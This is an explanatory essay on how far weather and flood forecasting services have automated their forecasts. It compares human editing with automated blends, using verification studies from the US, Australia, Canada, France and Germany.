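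In 2008 the service's Central Region, which has 38 offices, set up a team of managers and union representatives to standardise the process. The team began with a blended forecast for days 4 to 7. It then developed ForecastBuilder, a program that fills the grids once from a common source. Forecasters in neighbouring offices then edit them together. The team tried the program out across the region from October 2016 to March 2017, and *Producing a Consistent, Scientific, and Structurally Sound Forecast* (Just, Wiedenfeld and Greif, 2018) describes the experiment.

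The common source is now the National Blend of Models. For temperature, the system tracks each model's errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, corrects the new forecast for them, and gives more weight to the models that have recently done best (Manikin and Rudack 2026, *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*). This requires a reliable record of actual temperatures everywhere on the grid. There is no such record for visibility, so forecasters and researchers chose fixed weights for it, a process that Manikin and Rudack call very subjective. Wolyn (2020), in *Use of National Blend of Models for Forecast Consistency*, says the goal is for offices to start from a good forecast and adjust it where this would make an important change to its message.

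The two countries ended up with similar systems but introduced them differently. The American team tested each change in groups of offices, answered forecasters' comments, and got approval from a council of managers and union members before extending it to the whole region. In Australia, managers drove the change. The New South Wales office had been using FirstCut since 2012, but few forecasters elsewhere used it until national procedures made it standard in 2018 and 2019. Just and Foley think the Australian approach brought consistency to the whole country sooner but left staff less engaged with the changes.

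### What forecasters object to

Forecasters in both countries worry that blending averages out extremes. Just and Foley reply that if the models agree on a high-impact event, the blend will show it. That is true only if they also agree on its place and time. Suppose one model forecasts 60 mm of rain over one town and none over another 50 km away, and a second model forecasts the reverse. Both predict a dangerous storm, but a simple average shows only 30 mm in each town.

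The National Blend's developers have since found faults of this kind. Until 2026 its single-value wind forecast was the average of the range of possible winds, which was too low for strong winds. In one 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which threatened Jamaica in October 2025, the top wind was below 40 knots, although a hurricane by definition has winds of at least 64. Version 5.0 went into operation on 5 May 2026 and is described in *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026), from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. It uses past climate data to choose a value that may be higher than the average, and Manikin and Rudack show that it also takes in data from the National Hurricane Center. The new version forecast much stronger winds for Melissa. The forecasters were right about the problem, but part of the remedy was to improve the blend.

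Some forecasters would also rather publish one physically realistic scenario than a blurred mixture. If half the models bring a sudden wind change through a town at 2 pm and half at 6 pm, the average shows the wind turning gradually through the afternoon, which no model predicts. A fire crew needs to know that the change will be sudden. But a forecaster who picks 2 pm five days ahead is mostly guessing, and may have to switch to 6 pm the next day. In the Bureau's verification, forecasts based on the consensus were often steadier from one issue to the next than the official ones. To allow for both problems, the Bureau's process lets a forecaster add detail about an important wind change three days ahead, when the general situation is fairly certain. Just and Foley expect that forecasts will increasingly give probabilities, which would let forecasters explain both possible times instead of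 choosing one.

Another dispute is over what to treat as the true weather when correcting forecasts. The American blend learns its corrections from an analysis that combines observations with a short-range model, and some forecasters object that this tends to dampen the readings from airport weather stations. Just and Foley answer that airports are more open than the places where most people live. The developers have partly given way, and now correct the forecast to match station readings at the stations and the analysis everywhere else. This can leave small bullseyes on the map around the stations.

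The objection about feeling "automated out of a job" is more personal. Many forecasters entered the profession to make forecasts, and they feel they are losing that when they give up editing. Just and Foley reply that forecasters are needed more than ever because a growing number of users want help making decisions. That may well be true, but helping users make decisions is a different job from the one these forecasters wanted.

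### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the forecasters' union, NWSEO (2025), announced an agreement under which every forecast office in the contiguous United States would start the whole week's forecast from ForecastBuilder and the National Blend, and would keep the right to edit it. A year later, according to Manikin and Rudack, the blend was the official gridded forecast for days 4 to 7, and the national Weather Prediction Center made only minor edits, in consultation with local offices. Local forecasters still edited days 0 to 3, but the weather service planned to pursue a national process for those days soon.

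Staff shortages make this trend harder to interpret, because an office without enough people will probably edit less whatever its forecasters think of the blend. The union announced the agreement alongside a temporary plan that allowed neighbouring short-staffed offices to share staff and offer a reduced service. In 2026 the weather service still had more than 300 fewer employees than at the start of 2025, despite hiring about 274 people, according to E&E News' *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*.

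Because every office starts from the same blend, they all share its mistakes. The blend corrects for recent errors, so it can go wrong when the season changes. If the models ran too cold in late winter, the system may add several degrees to the first heat wave of the year, even though the models had already forecast it to be hot. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14* (2026) announced a fix, effective from 28 July, for anomalous temperatures that were especially noticeable near coasts and the Great Lakes. Local forecasters have to spot such errors until a fix arrives, which then improves the starting point for every office at once.

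The Bureau of Meteorology has also moved towards national production. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes National Production Services, a programme that produces and coordinates forecasts and warnings around the clock and assesses when the weather may call for a warning. *Enhancing NWP post-processing with IMPROVER* (Owen, Abellan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bureau has based its official forecast on calibrated consensus guidance for almost a decade, and that this has allowed it to automate more of the routine work.

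The Weather Company still uses its polygons. By 2020 it had extended the system to aviation hazards, seasonal outlooks and the removal of false echoes from radar maps. The company has more than 100 meteorologists, based in the United States, Britain, Korea and Japan, according to its marketing page *The human intelligence behind the forecast*. The page gives no figures for how much the meteorologists improve the forecast.

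According to the Met Office's *National capability weather intelligence*, the public in Britain gets automated forecasts through the agency's website and app, and software also produces "first-guess" weather warnings. If the Expert Weather Hub advises a correction to the model output, the change can in principle carry through to many forecasts without a forecaster editing each one. The Met Office has not published a threshold for the hub's interventions comparable to the Bureau's matrix. It says its meteorologists' own techniques are most useful in borderline cases, such as whether precipitation will fall as rain or snow and whether fog will form. The meteorologists compare current conditions with equations developed over decades of observation, and adjust the forecast if the model output looks unrealistic.

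## The case for moving people to system design and interpretation

Forecasters who supervise an automated system still spend their shifts on individual forecasts, even if they change only a few. Some meteorologists and hydrologists would rather leave the predictions to the computer and have people build and test the system and help users understand its output. For weather, they argue mainly that this would be a better use of forecasters' time. Their case for rivers rests on a more technical point, that nobody can rerun a hand-made forecast on past floods, which makes it hard to give a reliable probability for the next flood.

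### Mass's plan for the National Weather Service

The American atmospheric scientist Cliff Mass made the argument about time in *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (2018). He compared the service's official temperature forecasts with those of the National Blend of Models, then new, and found that the blend did as well or better out to seven days. The blend also did better on 12-hour precipitation. On a website that rates forecasts one to three days ahead, the service did not rank in the top four in Denver, Seattle or Washington, behind companies that had mostly stopped editing. These ratings are weaker evidence against editing than the comparison with the blend, because the companies also had better post-processing, to which Mass attributes their lead.

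Mass thought that editing had made more sense twenty years earlier, when models were too coarse to show local detail and forecasters could add it. He wanted the service to retire its grid-editing system and give forecasters other work. They would concentrate on forecasting the next few hours, help local agencies use probabilities, report faults to the system's developers, do local research, and prepare communities for extreme weather. They would also step in on the rare occasions when the automated system was failing.

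Under this plan, forecasters would at first work over the loop, much as they do at The Weather Company. But Mass expected that people would no longer be able to contribute directly to the forecast once machine learning became more advanced, "perhaps ten years from now", or around 2028.

He argued for putting communication first by citing the October 2017 fires in California's wine country, which killed 44 people. He considered the weather highly predictable and believed better communication could prevent such deaths. He offered no evidence of what people would have done differently, but if the forecast was already good, more editing of it would not have helped them.

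Readers of the post raised some good objections. One pointed out that Mass's figures covered temperature and precipitation but not hurricanes, tornadoes or freezing rain. Another, who taught forecasting at a university, reported that about 60% of students had beaten the weather service in a class contest over the previous five semesters. The teacher attributed this partly to students being able to concentrate on a couple of cities while the service's forecasters had many other duties. That supports Mass's complaint about workload, but it also suggests that people forecast better when they have time to think.

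### Why hand-made forecasts are hard to calibrate

Andrew Wood, a hydrologist then at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, led the Over-the-Loop project with colleagues there and at the University of Washington. The project automated every step of the river forecast, so its hydrologists worked as designers. According to UCAR, the motive was that many promising techniques had gone unused because they were incompatible with manual forecasting.

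Ensembles are the most obvious case. Hydrologists often adjust the rainfall or temperature that goes into a single river forecast, but they can't practically do this for every member of an ensemble, as Wood, Nijssen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Real-time demonstration and evaluation of over-the-loop medium-range ensemble streamflow forecasting*. With 100 members and ten places to forecast, a hydrologist would have 1,000 river forecasts to check, which would take almost 17 hours at a minute each.

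The hydrologist could instead correct the modelled soil and snow once, before the ensemble run, as the Colorado centre does. This solves the workload problem, but nobody can repeat the correction for past dates. Wood, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *A real-time evaluation and demonstration of strategies…*, accept that manual forecasting often gives skilful results, even with simple models, but object that it is "not reproducible". Repeating 30 years of daily forecasts would mean redoing about 11,000 mornings' work, and the hydrologist would already know when the big floods came. An automated system can run over the same 30 years without anyone making decisions during the run.

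Suppose a river floods a builder's yard when its flow passes 500 cubic metres per second. This morning 20 of 100 ensemble members pass that level, so the raw probability of a flood is 20%. The designers search 30 years of hindcasts and find 200 days when about 20 members passed it. The river flooded on 70 of them, so the calibrated probability is

70 ÷ 200 = 35%

Moving the stock costs the yard $3,000 and would save $10,000 in a flood, so moving it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 30%. The yard would leave its stock in place if it used the raw figure, but move it if it used the calibrated one.

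Suppose a hydrologist made the modelled soil wetter before this morning's run because the river was higher than simulated. The 20% already includes that correction, but the hindcasts contain no such corrections. If the raw probabilities in the hindcasts were too low because the modelled soil was too dry, raising today's figure to 35% would correct the same error twice.

The office could calibrate against the forecasts it issued, but if comparable days occurred at the same rate, two years of archived forecasts would contain only about 13 of them. If floods followed on five of those days, the estimate would be 38%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 68%. With the 200 hindcasts, the range is 28% to 42%. Both ranges should be wider, because several of the days may belong to the same wet spell. A longer archive would help only if the model and the forecasters' habits had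 stayed the same.

Those habits can differ a lot between colleagues. *Cohérence des prévisions et place de l'expertise* (Berthet, Valéry and colleagues, 2019) shows successive forecasts for a flood on the Auron at Bourges, in central France. Two teams took turns on duty, and one gave much narrower uncertainty ranges than the other, so the changes of shift are visible in the forecasts. A user comparing forecasts from the two teams could easily have thought that the river had become more predictable.

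Hindcasts are also useful for testing improvements. Pagano et al. (2014) cite a 2007 study that found no gain in the skill of American flood forecasts despite decades of investment. Services had not been measuring their progress, partly because some didn't archive their forecasts. With an automated system, a developer can change one component, rerun the same floods and see whether the forecasts improve. A dam operator can also use hindcasts to test a rule for releasing water on decades of forecasts before using it in a real flood.

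### Automating the hydrologist's corrections

A hydrologist's manual corrections exist for a reason, so an automated system needs something to replace them. Wood (2017) describes the replacements in *"Over the loop" streamflow forecasting*:

| Part of the forecast | What a hydrologist does | Automated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Recent weather | Corrects rainfall and temperature maps | 100 possible versions of each day's weather from 1970 to yesterday, all made by the same method |
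| Soil and snow | Adjusts the model until it matches the gauge | A particle filter, which favours the simulations closest to the gauge |
| Coming weather | Adjusts the forecast rain and temperature | Statistical correction of an 11-member weather ensemble |
| Remaining error | Adjusts the final river forecast | Post-processing trained on hindcasts |

The particle filter most closely imitates what a hydrologist does. The computer simulates the river basin 100 times, each time with slightly different past weather, which leads to different soil moisture and snow. It then gives the most weight to the simulations that best match the observed flow. If most simulations produce more flow than the gauge measured, the filter tends to favour those with drier soil.

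The filter automates the hydrologist's adjustment but not the diagnosis, so it will probably make the adjustment even when the real cause is a reservoir or an outdated rating curve, and then it makes the forecast worse. The project largely avoided this problem by concentrating on headwater basins, where dams usually matter less. One of its examples was the flow into Howard Hanson Reservoir in Washington State, which doesn't depend on how much water the reservoir's operator releases.

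The project showed that such a system could run every day in real time, but this doesn't establish that it forecasts better than a good hydrologist. *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* (Owen, 2026) reports a Californian comparison in which the forecasters' system generally did better than machine-learning models.

Removing people doesn't by itself bring the benefits of hindcasts. By 2017, Wood saw an irony in how American forecasting was being automated. The new systems covered large areas at resolutions down to about 250 metres, but they used uncalibrated models and mostly gave a single forecast without probabilities. Their developers had given up the hydrologist's corrections without replacing them with calibration.

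### Which river forecasts suit automation

In *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting*, Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues (2016) recommend different amounts of automation for different kinds of forecast. Flash flood forecasts suit automation because there is so little time to respond, and forecasts for long lead times suit it because the main task is to express uncertainty. Short-range flood forecasts on larger rivers are harder to automate, partly because hydrologists are used to working with meteorologists and dam operators, and partly because it is difficult to model how people alter the flow.

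Services had already divided the work along roughly these lines. At Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, regional experts wrote flood warnings as needed, while a centralised, automated system produced the short-term river flow forecasts, which began in 2013. In 2014, Pagano and his co-authors described the European and global flood awareness systems, EFAS and GloFAS, as almost completely automated. Google has since built its own automated flood system.

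Hydrologists had written little about automation, so Pagano and colleagues turned to meteorology, psychology and interface design. They concluded that designers should expect people to need new roles and should account for how automation changes people's behavior, sometimes for the worse. They also warned that people may misjudge how good the automated guidance is.

Meteorology is an imperfect guide for flood forecasting, however. Berthet and colleagues point out that meteorologists study one atmosphere, with equations that hold everywhere, while hydrologists must adapt their models to each river basin. A river model also has very few inputs, so one bad rain gauge can ruin the forecast, whereas a weather model takes in so many observations that a few bad ones do little harm.

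### Flash-flood warnings without a forecaster

Berthet and colleagues work for the French power company EDF and for Vigicrues, the state's flood forecasting network. Vigicrues requires a forecaster to examine and approve every forecast before publication, except on small, fast rivers, where waiting for a forecaster could use up most of the warning time.

Belleudy's *Le dispositif Vigicrues Flash* (2021) reports that the network's forecasters watch about 23,100 of the 120,000 km of French rivers more than a metre wide. This covers 75% of the people who live in flood-prone areas. The automatic service, Vigicrues Flash, opened in March 2017 for some of the other rivers. Every 15 minutes it uses new rainfall measurements to calculate the flow at about 16,000 points, on rivers that mostly have no gauge. If the flow passes a threshold, the service automatically phones, texts or emails the local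 authority. SPC Grand Delta's *Utilisation des services APIC & Vigicrues Flash* warns that on the smallest streams the water may rise less than an hour after the alert.

*Les évolutions du service d'avertissement sur les pluies intenses et les crues* (2020) explains that the designers took the thresholds from hindcasts, which are long series of past flows simulated with the same model. Suppose the model underestimates every flow on a stream by 30%. A flood of the size that comes once in ten years is really 50 cubic metres per second, but in the model it is 35. If a storm now brings a real flow of 60, the model puts it at 42. This correctly triggers a warning because it exceeds the model's own threshold of 35, even though it would fall short of the real threshold of 50. The method works as long as the model makes the same error today as it did in the past.

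Designers therefore have to decide where the model is reliable enough to use. According to Belleudy, they excluded basins smaller than 10 km², rivers that react to rain in under an hour and a half, and areas where snow, dams or underground drainage through limestone strongly affects the flow. Local flood forecasters then reviewed the selection using their knowledge of the ground, so that knowledge went into the system once, before the storms, instead of into each forecast. In 2021 a better rainfall product and an extension to Corsica let the designers add 1,179 stretches of river. By 2023 the service covered 38,000 km of river in more than 11,000 municipalities.

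According to *A new French flash flood warning service* (2016), the service's designers accepted from the start that it would sometimes raise false alarms and miss floods. They tested it that autumn with 110 municipalities and 30 prefectures, Janet reports in *Vigicrues Flash*. In 2026, Météo-France's *APIC-Vigicrues Flash* still described the warnings as automatic.

Godet, Payrastre and colleagues (2025) checked the warnings against measured floods in *Evaluating the French Flash Flood Warning System Using Hydrological and Impact Data*. They used the critical success index, which ignores the many days when nothing happened:

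hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

The average score was between 40% and 70%. A score of 50% could mean ten correct warnings, five missed floods and five false alarms. There were many more false alarms when only floods that did damage were counted, because a stream can flood a field without harming anyone.

Godet (2025) tested a redesign that also predicts damage. The redesign cut false alarms to about a sixth of their previous level for river stretches about 2 km long, but made much less difference for whole municipalities. Because the warnings go to municipalities, the authorities would gain most if the service also told them which stretch was at risk.

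### What designers decide

At Germany's weather service, DWD, the designers of AICON had to choose what kinds of error the model would make. Developers usually train an AI weather model to forecast several steps in a row and penalise its errors at each step. This improves its scores at longer lead times but blurs small features. Göcke and colleagues tried the method on a coarser version of AICON, with eight three-hour steps. In June 2025 this version beat the conventional model on most measures of the upper air in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it lost detail at scales below 1,000 km. The team decided to train the final model on single steps to keep the detail. That decision affects every forecast AICON makes, which is many more forecasts than a forecaster could edit.

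The designers also had to find out whether the model was fit for service. AICON began running around the clock on 2 September 2025. They also reran it for the previous six months, which gave them a full year of forecasts to check by the end of February 2026. A team of forecasters could not have rerun its own edits for past months in this way.

DWD's forecasters compared AICON with other models every day, looking mostly at Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead. They found that it handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, and sometimes exaggerated the effect of hills. The trial was also meant to give the forecasters time to learn to trust the model and to provide feedback to its developers. DWD approved AICON only after it had done well in both the forecasters' assessment and the statistical checks. Göcke and colleagues give no figures from the forecasters'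 assessment, so it is hard to tell how much it added. The forecasters also kept their own jobs, and AICON is now one of the sources behind DWD's weather warnings.

Designers also diagnose faults. A forecaster can learn to ignore AICON's false heavy rain along coasts, but the developers may be able to remove it. ECMWF fixed a similar problem in an early version of its AI model by giving soil moisture less weight in training. In August 2026, DWD was still looking for a solution for AICON.

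People may not keep their role in system design for long, however. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* describes one plausible scenario in which AI agents take over much of the coding and writing that engineers and scientists now do at forecasting centres. Staff would spend more of their time managing, developing tests and monitoring. They would no longer need to understand every layer of the code, but would need tests good enough to catch an agent's mistakes. Agents might also choose and steer some of the scientific experiments. The article recommends that centres keep their human expertise.

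### Explaining a forecast that nobody edited

Automated forecasts can leave users with more interpretation to do. Pagano and his co-authors report that after almost a decade of EFAS, some of its less technical users still struggled to interpret and apply its probabilities. Turning such a forecast into a warning also takes local knowledge of who and what would flood. Both tasks need a human interpreter, at least until software can do them.

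Berthet and colleagues doubt that people can interpret a forecast well without helping to make it. During a flood, French officials rely on the forecaster's explanation and on how convinced the forecaster sounds. EDF's dam managers also want to be able to call someone who takes responsibility for the forecast, however automated it is. Berthet and colleagues conclude that forecasters must stay involved enough in production to explain the forecast and its limits, as long as users want such conversations. If that is right, moving people from prediction to interpretation could make them worse interpreters. But forecasters can also learn how a system behaves without editing its output. DWD's forecasters probably learned more about AICON's weaknesses from their comparisons than they would have from overwriting its forecasts.

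### Failures the designers did not foresee

Designers can only plan for problems they have thought of. The designers of Vigicrues Flash didn't use it on streams affected by snow or dams because they knew the model couldn't handle them. They also set the service to appear as unavailable when too much rainfall data is missing, unless it has already detected a high risk. But a blocked bridge or a burst embankment doesn't appear in rainfall data. The model also doesn't use measured flows, even on streams that have a gauge, so a gauge could show a flood while the service showed none, which a forecaster watching both would notice.

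One answer is to have the automated system alert a forecaster when it may need human help. EDF and Vigicrues were working on alerts for when the river departs from the last approved forecast, or when a new automatic forecast differs sharply from it. Berthet and colleagues also want "stop points" in the automated process, where a forecaster can correct an input, switch models or restart the run. Mass's plan likewise keeps forecasters available for rare failures, although one of his readers expected them to grow complacent and notice too late. Under either arrangement, people would again supervise the automated process in the worst cases.

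Supporters of the design role can reply that removing a fault from the system improves every later forecast, while a forecaster's correction improves only one. This argument is strong when the fault is common, like AICON's with coastal rain, but much weaker when the fault first appears in a disastrous flood, because the repair comes too late for the people in that flood. On a small stream with less than an hour's notice, a forecaster may not have time to help them either, but on a large river below a dam, with two days' notice, a forecaster can phone the dam's operator and correct the forecast.

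## Does editing make weather forecasts more accurate?

Several weather services have tested whether editing makes forecasts more accurate. Nearly all the tests predate AI weather models, so they compare forecasters with older guidance. In most of them, edited forecasts were more accurate than the output of a single model, but no more accurate than a good corrected blend of several models, and sometimes less. Forecasters did better than this when they knew of a particular fault in the guidance, and in some cases of extreme heat up to three days ahead.

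### The same forecasts against different guidance

A small American pilot study shows how much the answer depends on the benchmark. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared the accuracy of official forecasts with that of model output statistics (MOS), the regression method that Glahn and Lowry published in 1972. The study covered forecasts up to 48 hours ahead for 30 cities from 1 July to 3 November 2003. Each city had its own forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather well. The study used MOS forecasts from four models, along with the simple average of the four.

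For temperature, the study used the average error. For the chance of rain it used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The official forecasts had an average temperature error of 2.35°F (1.3°C) and a rain score of 0.094. Putting these figures into the added-value formula gives:

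| Guidance | Temperature error (°F) | Added value of official forecast | Rain score | Added value of official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single-model MOS | 2.68 | 12% | 0.101 | 7% |
| Best single-model MOS | 2.56 | 8% | 0.093 | −1% |
| Average of all four | 2.29 | −3% | 0.090 | −4% |

Every row evaluates the same human forecasts. The forecasters' work looks useful compared with one model's MOS, at least for temperature, but slightly harmful compared with the average. The 0.06°F difference from the average is too small for anyone to notice, but the average needed no meteorologist. The forecasters had a smaller error than the average for the first day's maximum (2.04°F versus 2.10°F) and a larger one for the first night's minimum (2.26°F versus 2.10°F).

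Baars and Mass (2005) compared National Weather Service forecasts with model output statistics (MOS) at 29 places from August 2003 to August 2004. The average of three models' MOS forecasts matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every location, and weighting the models by their recent performance did better still. The forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

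Rain forecasts from the Weather Prediction Center, a national office of the US weather service, show the same pattern with larger numbers. Its forecasters drew contours of expected rainfall by hand, and software turned them into a grid. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues scored these forecasts with the threat score, another name for the critical success index used for the French flash-flood warnings.

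In one-day-ahead forecasts of an inch (25 mm) or more of rain in 24 hours, the forecasters beat two raw American models by 20–40% over two decades. The threat score of one of those models, the Global Forecast System (GFS), rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that pace, the model would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 level. The forecasters beat ECMWF's model by only 5–15% between 2008 and 2012. In 2012, they had no statistically significant lead, either one or three days ahead, over a bias-corrected automated ensemble blend that was ready an hour earlier.

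Staff checked how that blend had performed about every six weeks and then adjusted its nine settings for correcting errors. So the forecasters had, in effect, tied with a few designers who worked on the same problem less often.

In 2012, the forecasters' maximum temperature forecasts were more accurate than those of every raw model in the comparison. But the average of ECMWF's ensemble, after software had corrected it for its recent errors, was significantly more accurate than the forecasters at five to seven days ahead.

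Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, compared official American forecasts at 79 stations from September 2012 to September 2014 with two versions of MOS guidance that differed only in the underlying weather model. One used the GFS, and the other, still experimental, used ECMWF's model. For the chance of rain, the official forecasts were better than the GFS version but worse than the ECMWF version. The ECMWF version was also consistently better than the official forecasts for minimum temperature, hourly temperature and dew point (a measure of humidity), especially at longer lead times. The forecasters were slightly better for maximum temperature.

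A weather service deciding whether to keep editing should mainly compare its edited forecasts with its best automated guidance, because that is presumably what it would publish if it stopped editing. Forecasters did still improve on single models at the time. At the Weather Prediction Center, forecasters working more than 36 hours ahead relied almost entirely on blending the models by judgement, which the automated blend later did by formula. Much of their measured advantage over any one model probably came from this blending.

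### Unfair comparisons

Even when the benchmark is good guidance, a test can favour one side, most often because of timing. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) compared official American forecasts with MOS at about 1,200 stations from October 2005 to September 2007. The MOS guidance had been out for seven or eight hours by the time each official forecast counted for the test. Forecasters could use newer observations and sometimes newer model runs, so some of their apparent skill came from fresher data.

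Fresher data can't explain all of the forecasters' advantage, however. Novak and colleagues also checked the Weather Prediction Center's maximum temperature forecasts at 448 places from 2007 to 2012. The preliminary forecasts were 7–9% better than MOS guidance that was eight hours older, and 4–5% better than MOS guidance that came out four hours after them. But the forecasters could consult ECMWF's model and several ensembles, while the MOS guidance came from the GFS alone, so their advantage may have come mainly from having better models.

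Comparisons at weather stations usually favour the automated guidance, because a MOS forecast applies to the station's exact site, while the official forecast in Ruth and colleagues' test applied to a square 5 km across. In the mountains, the middle of the square can be hundreds of metres above or below the station. This height difference probably explains part of the large regional spread in the results. In the year to September 2007, official forecasts of maximum temperature one to three days ahead were up to 26% better than MOS at offices in the central plains, and up to 31% worse in the mountainous West.

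The weather service had already run a fairer test in the West, from December 2004 to September 2005. The test compared the official forecast with a version of MOS spread over the same grid, at 217 ordinary stations and 121 remote ones that had no MOS forecast of their own. Local forecasters had helped choose the sites. The gridded MOS still had smaller errors than the official forecast at both kinds of site. But the test only covered days four to seven, so it doesn't show that forecasters also did worse at shorter lead times.

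The result also depends on what the forecasts are checked against. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017) compared the official forecasts with the new National Blend of Models for July to October 2016. The two had similar skill for temperature when checked against measurements at 1,319 stations, but the blend looked better when checked against the gridded analysis on which its corrections are based. Mass later found the blend as good or better out to seven days, which is fairly consistent with these results because the blend was still improving.

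Automated systems and human forecasters sometimes predict different things. For years, the automated wind forecasts at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology predicted the typical wind at a given moment, such as 3 pm. The Bureau's forecasters aimed closer to the strongest sustained wind during the hour, because they needed that for warnings. Whichever measurement the Bureau used to check the forecasts, one set would look wrong. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Bureau found the mismatch and split the forecast into two. The Bureau then worked out a simple equation relating the two kinds of wind. In a test on past forecasts for spring 2019, this equation predicted the hour's strongest sustained wind better than either the forecasters or the old automated forecasts had.

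Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Using Evidence to Streamline Forecast Production*, use the term "service tensions" for the conflicts that arise when a single number has to serve several purposes. Forecasters had been balancing these purposes by editing. Some of those edits would count as mistakes in an accuracy score even though they did what the warning service needed.

### The Winnipeg experiment

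In 2001 the Canadian weather office responsible for the Prairies automated its forecasts for days three to five, mainly because of its workload. The public complained, and so did meteorologists who were sure they could do better. The office offered to score anyone who wanted to try, but nobody formally accepted for more than three years. Then Dave Carlsen, who had the office's best forecast scores in 2004, agreed to a ten-week test, which Purcell and Carlsen describe.

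From 30 September to 15 December 2004, Carlsen revised the automated forecasts for Edmonton, Calgary, Regina, Saskatoon and Winnipeg. He compared them with an average of other forecasts, including those from several models and private companies. If the temperatures differed by three degrees or more, he looked more closely and decided whether to change the forecast. Autumn was a good time to do this because low cloud makes the automated forecasts on the Prairies especially poor then.

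The office also entered a crude automatic rule, which staff nicknamed the "Very Idiotic but Potentially Embarrassing Routine", or VIPER. The rule made every forecast cloudier by a category or two. If the day's high was less than nine degrees above the low, it raised the high to make the gap nine degrees. It also briefly adjusted the chance of rain or snow, until that stopped working.

| Part of the forecast | Carlsen's changes (share that helped) | Effect on error | VIPER's changes (share that helped) | Effect on error |
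|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 310 (82%) | −57% | 583 (78%) | −54% |
| Temperature | 102 (71%) | −6% | 156 (71%) | −18% |
| Rain and snow | 75 (36%) | +7% | 9 (under half) | +1% |
| Wind | 8 (3 of 8) | Slightly worse | None | None |
| Overall | 495 (72%) | −4% | 748 (76%) | −9% |

Both cut the overall error much less than the cloud figures might suggest, because the scoring weighted each part of the forecast by its importance to the public in a survey. People cared most about rain and snow and least about cloud, where Carlsen did best.

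The share of changes that helped is also a poor guide to accuracy, because it leaves out how much each change helped or hurt. Carlsen had some early successes changing overnight lows, but a run of very large errors then wiped out those gains, and he stopped changing the lows. A forecaster who remembers how often edits worked, but not by how much, could easily become overconfident.

One meteorologist over ten weeks is a small sample, and a different person might have done better with rain. But Carlsen was a strong forecaster working in a favourable season. His successful changes mostly corrected known biases, and he said they would be easy to automate. Both methods made too many errors at that range to be useful for the unusual events where meteorological judgement should have helped most.

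The older Canadian figures are similar. Over the five years to January 2001, when people still edited these forecasts, their edits reduced the average error in day-three maximum temperatures by 0.15 degrees, or about 4%, to 4.01 degrees, but made forecasts of overnight lows less accurate.

### Australian forecasters and the automated draft

The Bureau of Meteorology has probably examined its own editing more closely than any other service has. Since 2015 its staff have compared the official forecast grids with an automated alternative made from its consensus forecast. They check both against weather stations, as forecasters requested, because forecasters trusted stations more than the Bureau's gridded analyses. According to Just and Foley, the official and automated forecasts were broadly comparable in quality. Foley and colleagues thought the results made a strong case for relying more on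 automation, particularly towards the end of the seven-day forecast.

The "comparable" results include some large gains and losses, though. Loveday and colleagues measure these in lead days. A gain of one lead day means a two-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast used to be. Numerical models have historically gained about one lead day per decade, so even half a day is a large difference.

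In the Northern Territory, forecasters' edits made temperature forecasts less accurate throughout the dry season of May to September 2016. The forecasters didn't know this because they had no access to the scores at the time. After seeing the results, they mostly left the automated guidance alone, which gained them more than a day of skill at shorter lead times in later seasons.

In southwestern Western Australia, by contrast, editing made forecasts more accurate. The automated winds were too light because the Bureau calibrated the guidance with readings from private weather stations, some of which had instruments at non-standard heights. Forecasters raised the winds, and at short lead times in winter 2023 the official forecasts were as accurate as automated ones issued one to two days later. Inland, the automated chance of rain was too low. Forecasters recalibrated it using past scores,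 which gained them half a day to a day of lead time.

In these two cases, forecasters saw where the guidance went wrong and applied a correction systematically. This is good evidence that people can improve a forecast, but software can apply the same correction. When the Bureau's scientists saw that forecasters were beating the guidance for winds on high mountain peaks, they interviewed the forecasters about their methods and wrote those methods into the automated system. In a test on the summer of 2017–18, the new version beat the old guidance. It also beat the forecasters at five to seven days ahead, probably because it applied their method every time.

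Forecasters had another reason for distrusting the guidance, which was that it seemed to jump around from one day to the next. They dislike changing a published forecast if they may have to change it back. To measure this, the Bureau developed the flip-flop index, which Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018), in *Flip-Flop Index*, define for a series of *n* forecasts of the same event as

(sum of all the changes − difference between the highest and lowest forecast) ÷ (n − 2)

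Suppose the forecasts for Saturday's maximum, issued on four successive days, are 24, 28, 24 and 28 degrees. The changes add up to 12 and the range is 4, so the index is (12 − 4) ÷ 2, or 4 degrees. If the forecasts were 24, 25, 27 and 28, the changes would add up to 4, the same as the range, and the index would be zero. It is zero whenever the forecasts move in only one direction. The index doesn't measure accuracy, because the formula doesn't include Saturday's actual maximum.

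The Bureau used this index when it found that consensus forecasts were often the steadier ones, so the complaint was mostly wrong about blends, though it was fairer about single models. Ruth and colleagues used a similar score, in which 1 means no swings, on forecasts of the maximum temperature in Chicago on 30 April 2007. Station MOS scored 0.37, the official forecast 0.65, and gridded MOS, which averaged the two latest model runs, 0.73. Averaging the runs made the forecasts steadier with little difference to accuracy.

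### Three days in a year

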